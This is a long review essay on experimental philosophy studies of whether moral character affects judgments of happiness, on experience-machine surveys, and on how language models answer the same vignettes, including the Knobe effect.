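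In one vignette, Simon is a wealthy plantation owner in the American South in the early 1800s. His slaves live in harsh conditions and often suffer cruel treatment, as is typical of the region, and he pays little attention to their fate. Bernard is a wealthy doctor in the same time and place who has cured many people. Both men have a close family, a rich social life and interesting hobbies. They are cheerful, relaxed and untroubled, and they sleep well. The other vignette is set among thirteenth-century nomadic tribes. Joron tortures men and women from outside his tribe after successful raids, while Tunkur, a trader, treats outsiders with respect and shows mercy to defeated enemies.

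The 164 participants each read one pair of stories on a single screen and rated from 1 to 7 whether each man was morally good and whether he was happy. They rated the good men much higher than the bad men on morality (d = 1.85). The difference in happiness ratings was much smaller (d = 0.35), and the bad men's average happiness rating was still close to 6. About four in five participants gave both men the same happiness rating.

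This 0.35 is comparable to the 0.55 from the within-subjects form of the 2017 study because both come from the within-subjects formula. (Dividing the reported t of 7.44 by √184 gives 0.55, and the new experiment's F of 19.55 gives √19.55/√164, or 0.35.) By this measure, the moral effect fell by more than a third. The real reduction is probably larger, because the new figure includes participants who may have doubted the men's good feelings, whereas Phillips and colleagues had removed the doubters. But Kneer and Haybron's remark that the link between happiness and morality essentially vanished in their scenarios is too strong, because a small minority of participants still shifted the average.

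The reason the effect shrank is also unclear, because the new vignettes differ from the old ones in several ways. Two of the differences are that the men's wrongdoing is socially accepted and that the men are described as untroubled and sleeping well. Kneer and Haybron credit both, but their design can't separate them. The share of identical ratings for Sarah, about 80%, is the same as for the slaveholder and the warrior, although nobody around Sarah would approve of poisoning children. Social acceptance may therefore matter less than Kneer and Haybron suppose, and removing the distracting details about alcohol and sexual abuse may matter more.

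Sarah and Simon also differ in what they feel good about. Sarah feels good because she poisons children, while Simon feels good because of his family, hobbies and leisurely life, and hardly thinks about the people he enslaves. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao proposed in 2014 that good feelings don't count towards happiness when the person has a moral duty not to have them. It is wrong to enjoy killing children, but it isn't obviously wrong for a slaveholder to enjoy his daughter's company. Their theory could therefore allow that Simon is happy and Sarah is not, which would make Simon a poor test of it.

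There is also a slip in the wording. Simon "takes great pleasure in everyday activities", while Bernard only "takes pleasure in many everyday activities". Simon, the slaveholder, seems to enjoy himself slightly more, which would make the moral effect look smaller than it is. Most participants probably didn't notice the difference, but in a study of small effects the two descriptions should match.

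Lastly, participants in the new experiment could say directly that Simon was a bad man. In 2017, participants rated the character only on happiness, and Kneer and Haybron mention that people may use whatever scale they are given to express disapproval. People who have already condemned Simon on one scale have less reason to condemn him on the next.

At the end, participants read descriptions of two uses of the word "happy" and chose the more appropriate one. About four in five said that calling Mary happy means only that she has a positive state of mind, and the rest said it also means that she is a morally good person. This closely matches the vignette results but adds less evidence than it seems to, because participants answered after rating the vignettes and may have wanted to be consistent. The options also left out the view that a happy person need not be especially good but can't be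 wicked. Surprisingly, an exploratory analysis found that more religious participants were slightly less likely to rate the two men differently (r = −0.21).

### A good life and a happy one

Many philosophers have felt that something is missing from the contented slaveholder's life, even if most people think he is happy. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, suggest that these philosophers were responding to a concept other than happiness. They gave 283 Americans a story about the slaveholder, the warrior or, in a new story, a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Each man was paired with a decent counterpart. Participants rated whether each man was morally good, was happy, was doing well (meant to express well-being) and led a good life.

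| Statement about the man | Effect of his morals (d) |
|---|---|
| He is a morally good person | 2.03 |
| He leads a good life | 1.02 |
| He is doing well | 0.43 |
| He is happy | 0.36 |

Participants rated the decent men's lives near the top of the scale for "leads a good life", and the wicked men's lives about the midpoint on average. They rated the wicked men's characters near the bottom, so "a good life" can't just mean a morally good life. Kneer and Haybron conclude that people ordinarily use the phrase for a life that is good overall, counting both how well things go for the person and how well the person behaves. If they are right, anyone who argues that a slaveholder lacks happiness or well-being because he intuitively doesn't lead a good life is confusing two concepts.

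In the abstract, they say that for a large majority, bad character had no impact at all on happiness or well-being. The words "for a large majority" are essential, because morality did have a statistically significant effect on happiness on average. The size of the effect ranged from 0.20, which was not significant, to 0.44 across the three stories, and roughly a quarter of the participants produced it. There was also a minority on the other side, as about a third of participants rated the wicked man's life as no less good than the decent man's.

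This is stronger evidence than the earlier draft that people separate happiness from moral approval, because the same participants made both judgments about the same men. They clearly noticed the slavery and thought it relevant to one question, but most thought it irrelevant to another. The share of identical ratings did not differ detectably between "is happy" and "is doing well". This counts against the objection that four similar statements in a row invite people to draw distinctions they wouldn't otherwise make, since the format should have led them to separate those two statements as well.

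### Peace of mind

Prinzing and Fredrickson (2023), in *No Peace for the Wicked?*, varied peace of mind while keeping the wrongdoing the same, which neither of the experiments above did. They hypothesized that people expect immorality to disturb a person's inner harmony, and that this turmoil gets in the way of pleasant emotions and satisfaction. Plato held a similar view in the *Republic*, where happiness is an inner harmony that requires virtue.

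A summary for the Cognitive Science Society describes two experiments in which people from across the United States read about characters living morally good or bad lives. In one, the characters' morality affected judgments of both inner harmony and happiness. Once the analysis accounted for how much harmony a participant attributed to a character, the character's morality no longer helped to predict the happiness rating.

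On its own, that analysis is weak evidence about causes. It would give the same result if people first decided that a thief isn't happy and then inferred that he can't be at peace, or if they treated the two questions as nearly the same. The other experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers controlled what people read. Some participants read the usual story, and others read it with added statements that the character is at peace and experiences inner harmony. Bad characters got lower ratings than good ones for both harmony and happiness in the usual story, but morality had no effect on either rating when the statements were added.

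This result favours the version of the objection in which readers fill in gaps. If people refused to believe good things about wrongdoers, they would not have believed that the wrongdoer had inner harmony. But they did believe it, and they judged the wrongdoer to be as happy as the good person. They disagree with Plato here, since they seem to think that happiness needs inner harmony but that a bad person can sometimes have that harmony.

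It also changes what a descriptive conception of happiness should include. The original story already included pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones and satisfaction with life, and these weren't enough to remove the moral effect. Either people treat inner harmony as a further psychological ingredient of happiness, or they take it as a sign of whether the stated feelings are genuine and likely to last, and on both readings morality is not part of the concept.

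A defender of the evaluative concept could object that the added sentences nearly state that the character is happy. If "experiences inner harmony" is close to a synonym for "is truly happy", then readers who agree that the character is happy are only repeating the text, as they may have done with "feels good" in Study 4 of *True Happiness*. A researcher could settle this with a further control that describes someone as at peace but often sad and dissatisfied. If people called that person happy too, the phrase would be too close in meaning to "happy" to be a fair test.

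### How well the 2017 studies answer the objection

Phillips and colleagues anticipated that readers might doubt that the character felt good. Their best defence is that they excluded participants who denied this and measured perceived feelings separately in Study 4.

The exclusions removed much of the doubt about the described feelings. In the within-subjects form, the test statistic for the moral effect was 133.98 among all 279 participants and 48.65 among the 184 who accepted those feelings. If the other 95 had responded like the 184, the statistic for the full sample would have been only about 74. The people who denied the feelings therefore showed a much larger moral effect, as the objection predicts, but a clear effect remained without them. However, the three true-or-false statements didn't cover inner turmoil, and some participants marked all of them true but still wrote that Garrett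 was too sick to be happy.

Excluding people after they have read the stories also skews the sample. About half of those who read about Garrett failed the check, and those who passed may be the people most inclined to take a text literally. Nobody knows how the others would have rated a Garrett they found believable.

Study 4 is good evidence against the idea that readers imagine the poisoner feeling bad from day to day, but it provides little evidence about hidden turmoil or the feelings of a true self. Prinzing and Fredrickson's results also conflict with Study 4. In their three experiments, with 1,185 participants, immorality changed the psychological states that people attributed to a character, including feelings and attitudes. The discrepancy may arise because the 2017 ratings of "feels good" were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

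So the defence succeeds against the simpler version of the objection and mostly fails against the other. But Kneer and Haybron's reanalysis covers only the first of the five studies, and it doesn't explain why most children and adults in the experiments by Yang and colleagues judged a sad, kind child to be happier than a cheerful thief. Inner harmony might explain that too, if people think the kind child is sad for others but at peace with himself. Yang and colleagues didn't ask participants about this.

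Later work has moved from testing only whether the effect exists to explaining it. *Why Do Evaluative Judgments Affect Emotion Attributions?* (Prinzing, Earp and Knobe, 2023), which shares an author with *True Happiness*, compares the true-self account with an explanation based on fittingness, meaning whether an emotion is merited by what it is about. The fittingness explanation would keep an evaluative ingredient in happiness attributions, while the true-self account need not.

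### Stories on which the two sides disagree

To settle the dispute, a study needs pairs of stories that vary the wrongdoing and the signs of a troubled mind separately, whether its readers are people or language models. Comparing a good character with a bad one isn't enough, because both sides expect the bad one to get a lower happiness rating. In every row below, the story says the characters feel good and are satisfied with their lives.

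| Story | Prediction if morality is part of the concept | Prediction if immorality only suggests a troubled mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both Sarahs are at peace with themselves and untroubled | The kind Sarah is happier | They are equally happy |
| Tom steals to pay for concert tickets, not alcohol | The gap between the good and bad Tom stays the same | The gap shrinks |
| A kind janitor drinks heavily, and a thief is sober and untroubled | The kind janitor may well be happier | The thief is happier |
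| One slaveholder is pleased by his slaves' suffering, another by his family, and both are at peace | The first is less happy, if what matters is whether the pleasure is merited | They are equally happy |

Prinzing and Fredrickson have in effect run the comparison in the first row, and their result supports the troubled-mind explanation. The alcohol comparison is the easiest to add because it changes only a few words of an existing vignette. Comparing the kind drinker with the sober thief is a more demanding test, because the two explanations can predict opposite rankings, not just gaps of different sizes. However, an evaluative concept also has a descriptive side, so a defender of the evaluative view could accept that drinking lowers the janitor's happiness and dispute only how much.

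The two slaveholder cases address a weakness in Kneer and Haybron's design, where the wicked men's pleasure didn't come from their wickedness. Both men should be described as at peace, because readers will otherwise suspect that someone who enjoys others' suffering is disturbed, and a lower happiness rating for him could reflect either a troubled mind or his immorality. Researchers should also ask participants whether they believe this description and how the man feels deep down. If participants accept that the cruel slaveholder is untroubled deep down and still rate him as less happy, the troubled-mind explanation fails for them, and it would be reasonable to say that they have an evaluative conception of happiness.

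## Experience machines and deceived lives

People may doubt that a poisoner or a slaveholder feels as good as the story says. They have less reason to doubt this about someone living in a pleasant illusion, because this person has done nothing wrong and doesn't know that anything is missing. If people still refuse to call him happy, their concept of happiness probably requires something outside the mind, such as real friends or achievements. That concept would also be evaluative, but it would require contact with reality rather than moral goodness.

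Researchers have run many experiments on pleasant illusions. They have usually asked participants whether they would choose to live in one, and rarely whether a person living in one is happy.

### Nozick's argument against hedonism

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine can give its user any experience, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone and being loved in return. In the 1989 version, users plug in for life and forget having done so, so they aren't troubled by knowing that their experiences are artificial. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick then asks whether you would plug in.

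Nozick thought we had good reasons to refuse to plug in. In the original passage, *The Experience Machine*, he argues that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide" because he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years floating in a tank is brave, kind or witty.

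Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that a person's well-being depends only on that person's pleasure and pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* points out that the argument applies equally to any theory on which only mental states count. It has four steps:

1. If only the way experiences feel matters to well-being, a life in the machine is better for you than an ordinary life.
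2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even when they consider only what is good for themselves.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
4. So well-being doesn't depend only on how experiences feel.

Some readers have taken the experience machine thought experiment to prove that reality is valuable because most people value it. The encyclopedia rejects this argument because most people also value wealth, and it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about wealth is making a mistake. The better version claims only that the value of reality is the best explanation for why people refuse to plug in, so it fails if something else explains their refusals better.

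For decades, few philosophers worried about this. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists 28 authors who state or imply that the machine refutes hedonism or all such mental-state theories. Experiments then gave reasons to doubt the third step.

### Whether people would plug in

Most people refuse the experience machine when they read Nozick's own story. Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused.

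Weijers also asked the students to justify their choices. About a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down or wouldn't deliver the promised pleasure. About a tenth seemed to have added something to it, such as a frightening machine. (The encyclopedia objects that some of these students only called the machine unnatural, which is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.) Another 9% refused because users in the 1974 version come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and they thought coming out would be depressing. They were in effect refusing the machine to avoid unpleasant feelings, a reason a hedonist could accept. Weijers admits that people may invent such justifications after deciding, so these shares are only a rough guide to their actual reasons.

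#### Preferring the life one already has

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to leave the life they know. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reverses the choice. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to unplug. People should want to unplug if they refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, but stay if they just prefer the life they have.

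De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different versions of the story. One group learned that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third learned nothing about their real lives. Only 3 of the 24 students in the prison group wanted to unplug.

Those 3 students are the source of a widely repeated figure of 13%. The encyclopedia gives it as the share who chose reality in the reversed scenario, without mentioning that reality was a maximum-security prison. Anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to that, with or without status quo bias. The group also had only 24 students, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to about a third. De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original story, so the contrast between 84% and 13% comes from different students in different studies.

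Another version is more useful because it doesn't involve prison. Students were told only that their life outside was not at all like the one they had experienced, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith (2011) tested a similar story on a more varied group in two countries and found that 71% would stay. Status quo bias may explain this, but Smith suggested that people stay because leaving would mean losing everyone they know and having to form new relationships. Someone who stays for that reason is attached to particular people, and it would be odd to call this a bias even if those people turn out to be simulations.

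De Brigard has kept to his interpretation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences.

#### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the distractions one at a time. Four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, filled in the surveys, and each student read only one story. One story was a rewritten version of Nozick's choice. In another, students judged whether a stranger named Boris should plug in, because Weijers assumed that people judge more rationally when they have less at stake. In the last, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine, so neither option was the status quo.

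| Story | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Rewritten, choosing for oneself | about 32% |
| Choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| Choosing for a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | 55% |

The two middle figures follow from the differences between stories that Weijers reports in a later presentation, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). The total change is about 40 percentage points, but only the last step, of about 12 points, directly tests the effect of the status quo. Weijers had found a difference of the same size in an earlier run with other students, where 75 of 124 thought the half-plugged-in stranger should connect, compared with 45 of 93 for the ordinary stranger. That result fell just short of statistical significance. So status quo bias probably contributes to the refusals, but much less than the prison story suggests.

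The changes also affect more than bias. The last story adds that the stranger had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine, which is a reason to choose the machine whatever the status quo is. People choosing for a stranger may be less biased, as Weijers assumes, or they may just care less whether the stranger's life is real.

#### Losing friends and family

The later presentation also reports new surveys that test Smith's point about relationships. Weijers asked 140 American adults recruited online what would be best for them to do if they ignored the effects on family, friends and society. In the story, they had tried the machine before, and it gave an unpredictable mix of remarkable experiences, with occasional struggle and grief. This time 42% accepted the machine, a far larger share than among the students who read Nozick's original.

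Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own. Participants would never see these people again, but inside the machine they would experience contact with enhanced versions of them. Acceptance rose to 68%, which suggests that much of what people value in reality is the company of particular people. The rise doesn't mean that people disobeyed the instruction to think only of themselves, because losing one's family is bad for oneself too. Weijers also concludes that losing these relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32%. But those are shares of people, and they don't measure how much anyone values reality.

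In the first of these surveys, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed during the past week were more likely to accept. The link with depression makes sense if people compare the machine with their own lives. But Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these links could be due to chance.

#### A pill instead of a machine

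When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is a different offer as well as a more familiar one, so the rise need not reflect distrust of science-fiction machinery. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, people who take the pill still perceive the world, see their friends and do their jobs, but feel better about it than the circumstances warrant. The rise is therefore compatible with a strong preference for reality, and it may even be evidence for one, because people became more willing to take artificial pleasure when they could keep their real lives.

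#### Asking philosophers

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) tested whether philosophers follow the instructions of the thought experiment better than other people do, which would make their refusals to plug in better evidence. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across several versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or resisted some part of the story. One philosopher wrote that he couldn't ignore his dependents, although in Nozick's story they can plug in too. Training in philosophy apparently doesn't help much, and philosophers may also be biased, since they learned from textbooks that one should refuse.

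### Refusing the machine while calling its user happy

One of Weijers's participants gave this reason for not plugging in: "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". Someone else might refuse because they want to write a real novel, distrust the technology or can't bear to leave a partner. All of these reasons are compatible with thinking that life in the machine is blissful.

If readers thought Nozick's machine would make them miserable, a hedonist could agree that they should refuse to use it. His argument against hedonism therefore works only on readers who accept that the user has wonderful experiences and refuse anyway. On the descriptive conception of happiness, these readers have already accepted that the user has nearly everything that makes a person happy.

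Haybron holds that "happy" is primarily a psychological word in ordinary use. He is also one of the 28 authors on Weijers's list who treat the experience machine as a refutation of mental-state theories of well-being. These views are compatible because happiness can be one part of well-being and contact with reality another.

People might also refuse the machine because they think its user wouldn't really be happy. A commenter on The Brains Blog pointed out that Nozick's argument can be interpreted to mean either that the user isn't genuinely happy, or that the user is genuinely happy but people care more about other things. Even if every participant refused, researchers would still need to ask a separate question about whether the user is happy to tell these interpretations apart.

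Accepting the machine also does not show that someone considers the life inside it happy. A person might accept it to escape chronic pain and still say that the life inside it is a poor substitute for happiness.

Newer versions of the thought experiment get closer to a judgment about the person. Several philosophers ask readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine, so readers don't have to imagine giving up their own lives. Rowland (2017) asked which of two such lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% of participants chose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would.

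Even with that option, the choice would be hard to interpret. Suppose you are 95% sure that only feelings matter to well-being. Both lives feel the same, so you lose nothing by choosing the real one, and you gain something if you turn out to be wrong. It therefore makes sense to choose the real life even though you are almost certain the two are equally good. The encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) raise a different doubt, that people may prefer the real life for moral reasons, because it contributes something to the world.

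Asking participants to rate happiness largely avoids the freebie problem. A participant who thinks two people are equally happy can give both a 6, and gains nothing by rating the person with the real life higher.

### Whether a deceived person is happy

Haybron's early survey about the deluded man used the right kind of question. Participants called him happy but said he lacked well-being, as we would expect if people have a descriptive concept of happiness and a separate concept of well-being that depends partly on facts outside the mind.

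Haybron's survey work is weak evidence by itself. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, he describes it as pretty informal and says he would like to follow it up with better studies and larger samples. The description of the deluded man also doesn't specify what exactly has gone wrong in his life. People might react differently to a man whose business is secretly failing than to one whose wife secretly despises him.

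Phillips, Nyholm and Liao's story about the well-meaning nurse gives some independent support, although they designed it for another purpose. Participants rated her life lower when her medicine turned out to have harmed the children, but their ratings of her happiness did not detectably differ. But her one mistaken belief is mild compared with a false marriage or a simulated world.

These results contrast with the moral effect. If people's concept of happiness required a good life in every respect, a catastrophic life should count against happiness, as a wicked one seems to. Two commenters on The Brains Blog offered explanations of why it might not. Gualtiero, who defended a psychological reading of the Maria results, suggested that people can't imagine enjoying the murder of innocents but can easily imagine being happy without knowing the facts. Another commenter added that most people have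 at some time been happy about something that turned out to be false, so they find it easy to put themselves in the deluded man's place. On both explanations, people judge happiness by imagining how someone would feel, and they can imagine the deluded man's happiness more easily than the contented murderer's.

To check this, the second commenter also proposed asking people whether a man is happy if he loves doing something harmless but bizarre, such as peeling paint off walls. If people judge by imagining themselves in his place, they should hesitate to call the paint-peeler happy too, even though he has done nothing wrong and isn't mistaken about anything. If they hesitate only over the murderer, the wrongdoing itself is more likely the cause.

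On Phillips, Nyholm and Liao's theory, the cases differ in whether the person has a moral duty not to feel good. The deluded man may enjoy his life because he believes it is a fine one, but the nurse who knowingly poisons children has a duty not to feel good. The deception studies therefore count against an evaluative conception that requires contact with reality, but not against this moral one.

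The deceived businessman, an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, would make a good vignette for a larger study because it involves no machine for readers to distrust and no decision about plugging in. In one version, a successful man is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In the other, his experiences are the same, but everyone around him is pretending for their own gain. Philosophers have used the example to ask which life is better. A researcher could ask separate groups whether the businessman is happy and how well his life is going, and check that participants believe he never suspects the deception. If the deception lowers ratings of his life but not of his happiness, Haybron's result holds in a clearer case. If it lowers both, people's concept of happiness may require real love and respect.

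The vignette should come before any general question about well-being, because people's stated principles may not match their judgments of cases. Weijers describes asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make your life worse if you never experience its effects. They answer confidently but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult you never find out about. He reports this as personal experience, not a study, but the same gap between definitions and judgments appeared among the adults whom Yang and colleagues asked to explain happiness.

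### What language models have said about the machine

The PhilPapers survey asks professional philosophers for their positions on 100 questions, including whether they would enter the experience machine. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment posted online, gave five chatbots a selection of these questions and asked how each would answer if it had opinions on them. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 all chose not to enter the machine.

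The models' explanations are close to Nozick's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasons were authentic experiences and genuine relationships, and Gemini 1.5's was that real experiences, even negative ones, seem essential for a meaningful life. GPT-4o's answer was that the machine might offer pleasure but would mean losing genuine experiences and personal growth. None of the five explanations includes the claim that the user would be unhappy. Like human refusals, these answers are about whether to choose the machine, and they don't show whether the respondent would call its user happy.

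The models' answers are also weak evidence about choice. The post reports one answer from each model to one prompt, and companies have since replaced all five models. Ethics textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades, so a model could easily repeat the textbook answer. Giving a model the stories that changed people's minds would be more informative. If it favoured the machine more when the choice concerned a stranger who had already spent half his life there, it would at least be responding to some of the same details as the students. If it kept refusing and mentioning authenticity, it would more likely be recalling the textbook argument.

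Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used the PhilPapers questions in a much larger study. They collected the profiles of 277 real philosophers and told each model to answer as one of them, giving it the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. They then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. They report results for groups of questions and for individual questions that stand out. The experience machine isn't one of those individual questions, so we can't tell from the paper how many simulated philosophers would plug in.

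Its general result still affects how to read the five refusals. The seven models Shi and Haupt tested, one of which was a retrained copy of another, gave answers that varied less across philosophers than the philosophers' own answers did. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance within a question was 0.062 for the humans and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 10 of the questions. So when a model's answer is a refusal for every person it simulates, that doesn't mean nearly all real people would refuse the machine.

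The models also relied on stereotypes. Among the philosophers GPT-5.1 simulated, the correlation between specialising in philosophy of biology and favouring a biological view of personal identity was 0.93. Among the real philosophers in the large 2020 survey, no correlation between a specialism and a position was stronger than 0.29. Shi and Haupt tried to fix such problems by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on real philosophers' answers. After training, the relationships between its answers to different questions resembled the human ones more closely overall, but its answers to individual questions varied even less.

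Some of the missing variety comes from the method. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so two simulated philosophers could differ almost only because of the descriptions in their prompts. Two real philosophers with the same specialisms and the same kind of doctorate can still disagree about the experience machine, for reasons that no list of specialisms records. The real philosophers had also answered only 19% of the questions on average, while the models answered between 36% and 70%, so the two sets of answers don't cover quite the same questions.

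Abdel Haq and colleagues had people and GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of life stories, and their study is much better protected against contamination. A research assistant wrote the 28 basic stories before language models were widely available, and GPT-5.4 made its choices before the human results were public. Each story describes a completed life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, friends, hobbies and the cause of death. The researchers randomly varied the person's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health.

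Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The model was far more consistent, so its higher agreement doesn't mean that it is a better guide to people's preferences than they are. After accounting for these differences in consistency, the researchers estimate that the model picked the majority's true preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, although both estimates are very uncertain.

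GPT-5.4 also valued whole lives roughly as people did. The researchers calculated how much income each basic story was worth to people and to the model, and the two sets of values were closely related. The model matched people less well on some details. When it answered immediately, the order of the stories biased it in the opposite direction from people, and about five times as strongly. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life significantly more, relative to income, than people did.

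This is good evidence that a model can learn which lives people want, including from material that no textbook discusses. The study measured choices, so it is not evidence about how models attribute happiness. It also does not test deception, because none of the details the researchers varied made a person's experiences false. A study could test both by giving GPT-5.4 two copies of the same life, revealing in one that the man's wife and friends had only pretended to love him, and asking how happy he was and which life the model would prefer.

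## The Knobe effect in language models

Researchers have already tested language models on judgments about whether someone acted intentionally, which work much like happiness attributions. People call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful. This is the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who reported it in 2003 and later co-wrote several of the happiness studies. Like "happy", "intentionally" seems to be a purely psychological word, so whether someone did something intentionally should depend on what they knew and wanted, not on whether it was moral.

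### The chairman who doesn't care

In Knobe's most famous vignette, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help", so in both versions the chairman knows how the program will affect the environment and doesn't care.

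Knobe asked 78 people, each of whom read only one version, whether the chairman had acted intentionally. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said yes, compared with 23% of those who read about the help. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports that Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology studies, found a bigger gap (d = 1.75, against 1.45 in Knobe's data). But the effect may not appear everywhere. The Persian-language paper *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect") tried a variety of scenarios on an Iranian sample and did not find it.

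The explanations for the Knobe effect resemble those for the moral effect on happiness. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, ruled out several alternatives in four experiments and concluded that moral evaluation plays some role in people's concept of intentional action. Others think the concept is purely psychological and that people misapply it out of bias. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, count Kneer among them, so he has argued against a moral component in the concepts of both happiness and intentional action.

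The idea that immorality suggests a troubled mind also has a counterpart here. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises Uttich and Lombrozo as holding that breaking a norm changes people's view of someone's intentions more than following one does. We learn little about a chairman who goes along with helping the environment, because almost anyone would do the same, but one who knowingly harms it for money shows that the harm wasn't enough to stop him. On this account, morality matters as evidence about his mind, and the concept of intentional action need not include any moral condition.

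### Chatbots that always give the same answer

Park and colleagues gave the chairman story to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in 1,040 separate runs, half with each version. They asked how much blame the chairman deserved for the harm, or how much praise for the help, on a scale from 1 to 7. All 520 runs with the harmful version gave the maximum blame, and 516 of the 520 with the helpful version gave the maximum praise. (A passage in the supplement has GPT-3.5 giving top praise for the harm, but the main text and the table of results show that this was blame.)

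People in Many Labs 2 also blamed the chairman heavily (an average of 6.03) but gave him little praise (an average of 2.54). GPT-3.5 showed no such contrast when the options were in their original order. When Park and colleagues reversed the order, 94% of runs still gave the chairman the maximum blame, but 96% gave him no praise. In both orders, the model's usual answer about praise was the last option on the list.

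Park and colleagues call such uniformity the "correct answer" effect when at least 99% of runs agree, because the model responds to a matter of opinion as if it had one right answer. A thousand runs may then contain hardly more information than one, and an answer that is the same in nearly every run can still depend on the order of the options.

These ratings measure praise and blame, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5 considered the harm more intentional than the help. Park and colleagues asked about intention in another study, in which a director encourages either gay or straight kissing. People in Many Labs 2 rated the two about equally intentional (3.48 and 3.51), but GPT-3.5 rated encouraging gay kissing as less intentional than encouraging straight kissing (4.45 versus 5.59). This suggests that a socially sensitive detail can change a model's judgments of intention even when it doesn't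 change people's.

Almeida and colleagues asked directly whether the chairman acted intentionally. They collected about 100 answers from each of four fine-tuned models released in 2023: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Each model first rated blame or praise and then answered yes or no. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always answered yes for the harm version of the story and no for the help version. Llama 2's answers showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

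Cramér's V can be used to compare people and models on the same scale. It is 0 when the version of the story has no bearing on the answers and 1 when it determines every answer. It is about 0.59 for Knobe's data (the square root of 27.2/78, where 27.2 is the reported χ² statistic), 0.39 for Llama 2, and 1.00 for the other three models.

A model could always call the harm intentional and never call the help intentional without linking morality to intention more strongly than people do. Among people, 82% called the harm intentional and 23% called the help intentional, so a model that always gave the most common human answer would produce 100% and 0%. Answering this way would instead erase the moral effect on happiness ratings, because most people who rated both a good and a bad character in the 2017 study gave them identical ratings.

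The models might also have recognised the story, which philosophers have discussed for two decades, though recognising a study doesn't guarantee human-like answers. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 12 classic studies, including Knobe's, and found that the models usually recognised the studies but often failed to reproduce their results.

Almeida and colleagues repeated eight studies, none of which concerns happiness. One is about the chairman's decision, two are about hindsight, and the others are about deception, moral values, rule-breaking, consent and causation. The rule-breaking study is comparable to the happiness experiments because whether someone broke a rule also looks like a non-moral question. People were more inclined to say that a character broke a rule if he had defeated its purpose, but only if that purpose was morally good.

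All four models had this asymmetry too, and their answers varied almost as much as people's, so models don't inevitably give uniform answers. GPT-4's averages closely matched the human ones (r = 0.92), though it may have arrived at them differently. In people, opinions about whether the character had done something bad accounted for the extra weight of good purposes, but in GPT-4 the extra weight remained after the researchers controlled for those opinions.

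### Before and after fine-tuning

All five models had been fine-tuned, so their answers can't show whether the Knobe effect came from ordinary text or from fine-tuning. Park and colleagues considered both as possible causes of GPT-3.5's uniform answers but had no access to the model's internals.

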